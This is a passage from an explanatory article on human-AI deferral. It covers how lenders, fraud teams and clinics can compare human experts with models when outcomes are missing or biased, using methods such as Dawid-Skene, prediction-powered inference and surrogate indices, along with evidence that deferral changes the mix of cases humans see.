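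Over all 1,000 applications, however, the model makes 120 errors and the underwriter makes 180. The model does better because it wrongly refuses 55 people, compared with the underwriter's 120. In ordinary business, the people the underwriter wrongly refuses never get a loan, so the records contain no evidence that refusing them was a mistake.

Online shops have the same difficulty, because they can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if they let it through. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) object that standard learning to defer cannot handle this, since it needs a reference label to score every human decision. They mention two ways to work with the labels that are available.

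One way to compare decision-makers is to look at how many cases each refuses and how many bad cases each lets through. If two underwriters each receive 1,000 applications at random, and the first refuses 200 and sees 40 defaults while the second refuses 300 and sees 45, the first has made more good loans (760 against 655) and fewer bad ones. The lender can therefore rank them without knowing whether the people they refused would have repaid. If the second had seen only 25 defaults, the lender would have to decide whether 15 fewer defaults are worth 85 fewer good loans. The comparison also depends on random assignment, which ends once a deferral rule determines who gets which case.

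The other is to replace labels with rewards. A declined purchase earns nothing, an accepted fraudulent one loses money, and an accepted honest one makes money, so nobody has to guess whether a declined purchase was honest. Leitão and colleagues note that the method still needs a human decision on every training case.

Filling in missing outcomes with the system's own decisions is worse than leaving them blank. *A deployment-derived online banking fraud detection inference-log dataset* describes a public demonstration system, not run by a bank, that logged about 1,900 transactions a day in January 2026. People reviewed only the transactions to which the model gave a fraud probability above 0.43, and the system recorded the rest as legitimate. An audit of transactions between 0.30 and 0.43 found 12 frauds, and there may be more below 0.30. This is self-inclusion again, but here it raises the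 model's score. On these records, the model is right by definition whenever it gives an unaudited transaction a low score, and an analyst who correctly flagged that transaction as fraud would count as wrong.

Ranking granted loans avoids part of the problem. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) compared a model with the crowd of investors on a peer-to-peer lending site. It used loans with known outcomes to build one portfolio from the model's predictions of risk and another from the crowd's. The model's portfolio earned more for any amount lent. This is reasonable evidence that the model is better at ranking the loans that investors funded, but it cannot show whether either would have chosen well among unfunded loans.

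### What learning to defer asks of a fraud team

Leitão and colleagues work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Their running example is a shop with thousands of purchases a day and analysts who can review about 5% of them. Standard methods need a human decision on every training case, so the analysts would have to review many more purchases than their job requires. Some methods need every analyst's opinion on every case, so a team of five would get through only a fifth as many purchases as it would by splitting them up.

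Mozannar and Sontag's method of compensating for missing human decisions worked on CIFAR-10H, where the annotated images were a random sample. But fraud analysts mostly see purchases the model is unsure about, so their record on those is a poor guide to how they would do on the others. Using a deferral rule also creates this problem for training the next one, since the cases left to the model have no human decision. Leitão and colleagues conclude that a firm cannot use standard learning-to-defer methods to improve an existing deferral system or to update one with the data it produces.

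They also object that the usual rule ignores analysts' limited capacity. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, the rule sends that analyst every deferred case. A sensible manager would instead give that analyst the cases that colleagues are most likely to get wrong. Training the model and the rule together makes staffing matter even more, because the model can become useless on cases that the rule would normally send to analysts. If the analysts are away, the model has to decide those cases anyway.

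Researchers have since worked on both missing decisions and workload. For example, *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) cites a 2025 method that handles missing expert annotations and controls how work is distributed. Feedzai's researchers built a benchmark and then a new method.

### Simulated fraud analysts

In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 analysts who judge applications to open a bank account. They simulated the analysts because they knew of only two suitable public datasets with real decisions from several identifiable people, one of 4,374 chest X-rays and the other of 1,471 tweets. The applications come from *Turning the Tables*, in which Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) generated them from real, anonymised records of account-opening fraud.

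To produce an analyst's decision, Alves and colleagues start with the fraud label and flip it with some probability. If y = 1 means fraud and m = 1 means the analyst rejects the application, the probabilities are

$$P(m=1\mid y=0,x)=\sigma(\beta_0-\alpha s(x))$$

$$P(m=0\mid y=1,x)=\sigma(\beta_1+\alpha s(x))$$

Here σ is the function 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which turns any number z into a probability, and s(x) is a weighted sum of the application's features and a fraud model's score. A high s(x) makes the analyst more likely to accept the application. With β<sub>0</sub> = −2, β<sub>1</sub> = 0 and α = 1, raising s(x) from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of rejecting an honest applicant from 12% to 5% but raises the chance of accepting a fraudster from 50% to 73%. Some analysts follow the model's score closely, some use only a few features, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

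The benchmark also limits how many cases each analyst can take and includes absences. Its loss counts a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as about 0.05. In the main tests, giving risky cases to analysts at random worked best, with a loss of about 750 to 770, compared with 918 for the model alone. Two methods that tried to predict each analyst's mistakes had losses of about 765 to 790. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few frauds to learn from. One of the two methods did better than random assignment when the team had only analysts with simpler habits.

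The follow-up, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), presents DeCCaF, a method that needs only one analyst's decision per case. One model learns from the whole team's records to predict whether a given analyst will match the label on a given case. A solver then divides each batch of cases to maximize the expected number of correct decisions within everyone's workload limits. With nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

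In one typical scenario, the cost per 100 alerts was 3.40 with DeCCaF, 3.63 with an earlier method adapted to the task, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.58 with the classifier alone. DeCCaF's results were weakest when a missed fraud was about 88 times as costly as a false alarm. Its predictions of who would be right were then worse than chance, and in one of the two scenarios with these costs it did no better than random assignment. The training records were also based on the assumption that alerts had reached analysts at random. DeCCaF therefore removes the need for several opinions per case, but it doesn't solve the problem of learning from cases that an earlier rule selected.

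Both studies generate the simulated analysts' decisions from a label and then score them against the same label, so the analysts tend to share the label's errors, as Sun and colleagues' simulated readers did. The analysts' knowledge also comes from the label. They beat the model because the researcher gave them a low enough error rate, not by phoning the applicant, as a real analyst might.

Every application in these data has a label, even when an analyst rejects it, and FiFAR allows no time for labels to arrive. Its assignment methods train on months four to six and use month seven for validation. FiFAR is therefore useful for testing how to share work among people with different strengths, but researchers cannot use it to learn whether real analysts know things the model does not, or which label a bank should use to find out. Alves and colleagues say that a real system would need real experts'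 data, and that researchers should prefer real human decisions where they can get them.

### Learning from decisions that determined the outcomes

Like *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that records are complete. It starts from records of what an expert did and what happened next, which don't show what would have happened after the opposite decision. "Hidden confounding" means that the expert may also have acted on something missing from the file, such as an applicant's manner on the phone.

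Li and colleagues calculate a range of possible outcomes for each action and make deferral more likely the more the ranges overlap. The width of the ranges depends on an assumed limit Λ (capital lambda) on how much the hidden information affects the expert:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\leq\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\leq\Lambda$$

For a loan, e(x) is the share of applicants with file x whom the underwriter accepts, and e(x, u) is the chance that the underwriter accepts an applicant with file x and hidden information u. If Λ is 1, the underwriter knows nothing beyond the file.

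In an invented group, the underwriter accepted 60% of applicants, and 10% of those defaulted. If Λ is 2, between 5% and 20% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. If Λ is 3, the range is 3.3% to 30%. Suppose a repaid loan earns £300 and a default loses £1,500. When Λ is 2, accepting everyone would earn between £48 and £156 per application, which is better than refusing everyone and earning nothing. When Λ is 3, the result could be anything from a loss of £24 to a gain of £168, so the better action is uncertain and the case for deferring is stronger.

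The builder cannot determine Λ from the records, so has to choose it. Li and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, where the researcher knows the answers. They also assume that the expert who receives deferred cases is the one who made the past decisions and would decide the same way. In the example, the £72 per application that deferring would earn is what the underwriter's past decisions earned, so it may no longer apply if a different underwriter now does the job.

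### Old applications, new staff

A lender can run a new model on old applications overnight and compare its answers with known repayments. Because it can't do this with its current underwriters, it has to measure their accuracy on outcomes using decisions that they or their predecessors made at least a year ago, under the policy at the time. The lender is therefore comparing a newer model with older human decisions, which usually favors the model.

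Today's underwriters could read old files and say what they would have decided, much as Dressel and Farid's volunteers judged past defendants from short descriptions. But the underwriters could not phone the applicants, so the test would leave out some of the knowledge that makes a human worth consulting. It would also cover only applicants who got a loan.

Re-running the model can also mislead if its training data includes repayments made after the decisions being tested. In the opinion piece *Can loan officers outperform computers*, Wang objects to comparisons that fit an algorithm to borrowers' actual repayments and then credit it with choosing those borrowers well. He compares this to picking a portfolio for 2013 with data from 2014. If defaults are counted over one year, a fair test of decisions made in January 2025 can train the model only on loans granted by January 2024.

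Suppose a lender retrains its underwriters in January 2026 and they become better than the model at judging self-employed applicants. The first full-year outcomes arrive in January 2027, and until then a rule trained on defaults keeps sending those applicants to the model. With second opinions, the lender would see within weeks that the underwriters' decisions had changed, but not whether they had improved. Agreement labels are therefore still useful to a lender that also has outcomes.

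*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) notes that most deferral methods ignore such changes. Deferral can itself change how accurate people appear to be. Alves and colleagues point out in the DeCCaF paper that an analyst who receives all the hardest cases will seem to get worse. They suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and supply fresh training data. In lending, the outcomes of those cases would still take a year to arrive.

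### Underwriters and a model in the same experiment

Running human and automated underwriting at the same time avoids comparing loans of different ages. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending that compared human underwriters with an automated system. The experiment covered 140,000 applications, according to an earlier version of the paper by Jansen and colleagues. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a default rate 6.8% lower. Part of the extra profit may come from the higher interest rates on the machine's loans.

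Human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters did much worse, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable. A common deferral rule automates the easy cases and sends the difficult ones to people. At this lender, that rule would have sent people the loans on which they did worst compared with the machine. The gap was also larger where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, so better incentives might close some of it.

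The appendix to Jansen and colleagues' study plots defaults by month since the loan began against a curve fitted to data going back to 1997. A lender with such a curve can notice fairly early that a batch of loans is defaulting more than expected, but it cannot tell which of the remaining borrowers will default.

Even a randomised comparison measures outcomes only under the conditions in which it took place. Khoei (2026) asks why many lenders still rely on human underwriters if automation works so well, and proposes that people protect a lender when a shock makes its past data misleading. She tests this using the effect of COVID-19 on car lending. If she is right, a rule trained on repayments from calm years would send underwriters too few cases during a shock, when the lender most needed them.

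## Correcting an agreement-trained rule with a few outcomes

A builder with an archive of agreement labels can usually get some outcomes too. The clinic could order CT scans for a few hundred patients, and a lender always has some loans old enough to have defaulted. These outcomes may be too few to train a deferral rule from scratch, but they can help correct one already trained on agreement labels.

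### When there are only votes

If the clinic has only the panel's votes, it can at least leave out the vote of the doctor it is scoring. The doctor is then no longer scored against their own vote, but mistakes they share with the rest of the panel still count as correct.

A more ambitious approach uses the votes to estimate how reliable each voter is. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Their model gives each voter a table showing how likely that voter is to give each answer, depending on which answer is true. An algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority votes, and uses it to estimate the tables. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to voters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

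The Dawid-Skene model can work much better than counting votes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Two of the twelve were worse than chance. With three votes per item, the model recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote.

The model's key assumption, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, is that voters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed:

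$$P(v_1,\dots,v_M\mid y)=\prod_{j=1}^{M}P(v_j\mid y)$$

Shared errors break this assumption. In the simplest version of the model, each voter has a single accuracy a, and the agreement identity with zero covariance becomes

$$(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)=2A_{ij}-1$$

where A<sub>ij</sub> is how often voters i and j agree. Three voters have three agreement rates, which are enough to solve for their three accuracies.

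Suppose two doctors are each right on 70% of scans and are both wrong on 25%. A model is right on 80%, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. The doctors then agree with each other on 90% of scans and with the model on 62%. Solving the equations gives an estimated accuracy of 94.7% for each doctor and 63.4% for the model, so the model wrongly appears to be the least accurate of the three.

In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with simulated medical tests. Four similar blood tests tended to miss the same infected people, while a bacterial culture erred independently. A model that assumed all the tests erred independently underestimated the culture's specificity, which was 99%. Its 95% interval contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations. This is likely because, when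 only the culture detected an infection, the model treated the four negative blood tests as evidence that the patient was healthy and counted the culture result as a false positive.

Allowing for the shared misses raised that figure to 96.9%, but the researchers knew which tests belonged together. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that the usual models for dependent tests are hard to implement.

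Adding voters helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. In Hossain and colleagues' main set of ten language-model judges, the average correlation between errors was only 0.206, but the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when they all agreed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared ways of combining judges whose errors were even more correlated. The Dawid-Skene model was less accurate than majority vote on two of four datasets (70.7% against 72.0%, and 77.6% against 77.7%), equally accurate on the third and 0.8 percentage points more accurate on the fourth.

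Some deferral researchers have trained on labels inferred from votes. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* uses CROWDLAB, which combines the annotators' votes with the classifier's own predictions to produce a consensus label and a confidence score. The system outperformed the methods it was compared with on all seven test set-ups, but these comparisons were between whole systems, so they do not isolate the benefit of the labels. The classifier's predictions also help determine the label they are compared with, a form of self-inclusion that applies only to the humans under a simple majority vote.

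Knowing the true results for even a small share of cases can reduce bias more than a better model of the votes. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated five tests for a parasitic disease in 250 people, 8% of whom were infected. When the tests shared errors and nobody's true status was known, the average bias in estimated sensitivity ranged from −0.4 to 0.2. Knowing the true status of 20% of the people reduced the largest bias to about 0.1. Choosing the wrong statistical model mattered much less than having no true results.

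### Correcting the gap with a random sample

If the clinic has outcomes for a random sample of cases, it no longer has to assume anything about how errors overlap. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) combine a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. They measure the average error of the predictions on the cases that have both, then subtract it from the estimate based on predictions alone. The clinic can use panel labels as the predictions.

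For each scan, let D be 1 if only the doctor is right according to the CT result, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 otherwise. Let G be the same score according to the panel label. With N scans that have only panel labels and n that have both, the estimated gap between doctor and model is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}G_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D_i-G_i)$$

and its standard error is

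$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D-G)}{n}}$$

Suppose the clinic has 20,000 scans with only panel labels. The doctor matches the panel on 86% of them and the model matches it on 84%, so the measured gap is 2 points in the doctor's favour. The clinic then orders CT scans for another 500 randomly chosen patients. For 400 of these patients, the doctor and the model gave the same answer, so D and G are both zero. The other 100 divide as follows.

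| | Panel agrees with doctor | Panel agrees with model |
|---|---|---|
| CT shows doctor was right | 41 | 1 |
| CT shows model was right | 17 | 41 |

In this sample the doctor leads by 16 scans, or 3.2 points, according to the panel and trails by 16 according to CT. D − G averages −6.4 points, so the corrected gap is 2.0 − 6.4 = −4.4 points, which puts the model ahead. The variance of D − G is 0.140 and that of G is 0.200, so the standard error is √(0.200/20,000 + 0.140/500) = 0.017, or 1.7 points. The 95% interval runs from −7.7 to −1.1 points.

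Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 500 outcomes, so another 20,000 panel labels would barely narrow the interval. The archive can even make the estimate less precise. With two classes, this happens when the panel is wrong on more than about a quarter of the scans on which the doctor and the model disagree. (It was wrong on 18% here.)

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying every G by a weight λ chosen from the data. Setting λ to 0 ignores the agreement labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the labels are biased.

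| Method | Estimated gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 outcomes alone | −3.2 points | 2.0 | −7.1 to 0.7 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | −4.4 points | 1.7 | −7.7 to −1.1 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.63 | −4.0 points | 1.5 | −7.0 to −1.0 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that, for a comparison like this one, the archive reduces the number of outcomes needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between D and G. The squared correlation here is 0.42, so the clinic needs about 42% fewer CT scans than it would without panel labels. Errors that the panel shares with only one of the two readers lower this correlation, so the reduction is smallest where the panel labels are most misleading.

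Angelopoulos and colleagues trace their estimator to survey sampling and demonstrate the method in fields such as proteomics, astronomy and ecology. Using it to compare a doctor with a model extends this general statistical method to deferral. The formula requires the cases with known outcomes to be a random sample of the cases in question. If doctors ordered CT scans only for patients they were worried about, the correction would reflect those patients rather than all patients. A lender has a harder problem, because refused applicants have no outcomes to sample.

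The correction also moves the estimate towards whatever the outcome measures. At the child-protection hotline, correcting towards removals would defeat the purpose of label amalgamation.

### Why groups need many more outcomes

The model is probably better on average, but the clinic's deferral rule should depend on who is better at each kind of scan. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds, and the overall figures apply to each. With 500 outcomes, there are only 25 per kind, so the standard error rises from 1.7 points to about 7.6. A 95% interval then extends about 15 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to show who is better in most cases.

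By Chen and colleagues' formula, the clinic would need about 440 CT scans in one group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap there at the usual 5% significance level, even with the best weight on the panel labels. It would need nearly 9,000 for all 20 groups.

A clinic with 500 outcomes is better off correcting two or three broad groups, chosen in advance because it has some reason to suspect a shared error. In the blind-spot example, scans in which the heart hides part of the lung would be an obvious choice. If the clinic instead searched many groups for the largest apparent error, some of the error it found would be due to chance.

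### When only early measurements are available

A lender may have early payment records for its recent loans but no defaults yet. Athey and colleagues' surrogate index uses older loans, which have both, to predict the long-term outcome from early measurements and the applicant's file:

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

Here Y is the eventual outcome, S is the early measurements, and X is what was known at the start. The lender applies this prediction to recent loans and compares the average prediction for loans the underwriter decided with the average for loans the model decided.

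*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. In the lender's case, they would be:

- Applicants with the same file reach the underwriter or the model as if at random.
- Once the file and the early payments are known, who made the decision gives no further information about default.
- Early payments predict default in the same way for recent loans as for older ones.

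A recession would break the last assumption. The middle one, called surrogacy, is the hardest to defend. It fails if a decision affects default in a way that early payments don't reflect. For example, if the underwriter lets borrowers pay very little for the first six months, their early records will look good whether or not they default later.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy can fail even when a change affects the final outcome only through the early measurements. An unrecorded factor, such as help from relatives, may influence both early and later payments, and the index then overestimates the long-term effect. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early measurements but worsens the final outcome.

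Deferral adds a further difficulty, because a good underwriter or model may detect risks that early payments do not reveal. In the earlier example of 1,000 loans, half of the borrowers who missed an early payment later defaulted, compared with 7% of the others. Scoring each decision by these probabilities gives an expected accuracy of 74.4% for the underwriter and 77.4% for the model. The index correctly ranks the model first, whereas early missed payments alone produced a tie. But it shows a gap of 3 points instead of the true 6, because it does not measure how well the model tells apart borrowers with the same early record.

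Most tests of surrogate indices involve business decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is the closest to deferral because it learned a rule for choosing which customers to target. After the first month, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. A rule trained directly on one to six months' revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

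*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tested the method on randomised product experiments at Netflix. It concluded that the benefit of running more, shorter tests probably outweighs the greater reliability of measuring long-term effects directly. This is encouraging, but errors in the index may be more acceptable when deciding on a product change than on a loan or a diagnosis.

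A company's claim to use a surrogate index also needs checking because, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), practitioners sometimes use the term for a short-term effect multiplied by a conversion factor. A lender can use any index's predictions as the easily obtained labels in the prediction-powered formula and correct them with loans that have reached full term, provided those loans are comparable with the recent ones.

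### Sampling outcomes where the rules disagree

To revise the rule, the clinic can train a second one, even a rough one, on the outcomes it has and run both rules over the archive. The two rules will probably choose the same reader for most scans, so switching rules would change nothing for those. The clinic should use most of its next CT scans on the cases where they choose different readers.

Suppose the rules choose different readers for 3,000 of 20,000 scans. The clinic orders CT for 400 of these patients and for 100 of the other 17,000. Each of the 400 represents 7.5 scans and each of the 100 represents 170, so an estimate for the whole archive must use those numbers as weights. If the reader chosen by the old rule is right on 60% of the 3,000 scans and 90% of the 17,000, the rule's overall accuracy is 85.5%. An unweighted average of the 500 would give 66%.

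Suppose that on the 400 disputed scans, the new rule's reader alone was right on 90 and the old rule's reader alone was right on 50. The new rule is ahead by 40 scans, which is 10% of the disputed scans, or 1.5% of all scans with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. A simple random sample of 500 scans would have included only about 75 disputed ones, and the standard error would have been about 1.0 points, too large to tell which rule is better.

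With two classes, either the doctor or the model is right whenever they differ, so they must have given the same answer on the remaining 260 of the 400. If both answers are on file, the clinic can exclude cases where the answers match from this comparison in advance and use the CT scans for patients whose results could favour one rule.

The 100 scans outside the disputed group are still useful because both rules may send some of the same scans to the wrong reader, especially if the second rule started from the first. Sampling only their disagreements would miss these errors. The clinic also needs new outcomes to compare the rules, because a rule will look better than it is on the outcomes used to train it.

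The weighting follows standard survey practice. The sample sizes above are illustrative, and measuring how much such a plan saves would require an experiment on real deferral records.

### How the mix of cases changes human accuracy

All these corrections use past decisions to predict how well people will do on the cases they receive next. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that these predictions can fail because a deferral rule changes the mix of cases people see.

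They first tested three deferral methods on existing datasets. In a set of chest X-rays where only 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung cases, although the target was to defer 10% of all X-rays. When they made one class of tweets rarer in training, its share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to roughly 90%.

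They then recruited 300 people online to classify galaxies as smooth or non-smooth and kept 226 after excluding those who left the browser tab more than once. Each person saw 150 images that a deferral method had passed to humans. One group saw equal numbers of each class, and the other two groups saw 135 images from one class. All the images came from the same two pools, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. The figures marked "about" below are calculated from the others.

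| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth, half non-smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class was common and better on the rare one. The class mix had no significant effect on accuracy overall (p = 0.735), but its effect differed significantly between the two classes (p < 0.001). This is consistent with the lower totals in the last column, because people in the unbalanced groups mostly saw the class on which they did worse.

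Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. In the unbalanced groups, people who switched answers were more likely to be wrong after a longer run. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. The result is the opposite of the better-known prevalence effect, in which people tend to miss rare targets, such as weapons in luggage.

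The correct answers in this study were majority votes by earlier annotators, which could affect the accuracy figures. This is unlikely to explain the differences between the three groups, because they all saw images from the same pools. The participants were not experts and received no feedback, so radiologists might react differently or not at all.

If they did react this way, better labels for past decisions would not solve the problem. Suppose CT results show that doctors are right on 72% of a certain kind of scan and the model on 68%. The rule sends those scans to the doctors, who now see long runs of similar cases, and their accuracy falls to 62%. The 72% estimate was correct for the old mix of cases, but the model would now be the better choice.

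Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix of deferred cases may be uneven, or accounting for its effect in the deferral method. A clinic would also need to collect new outcomes after the rule goes into use to check whether the doctors are still as accurate as before.
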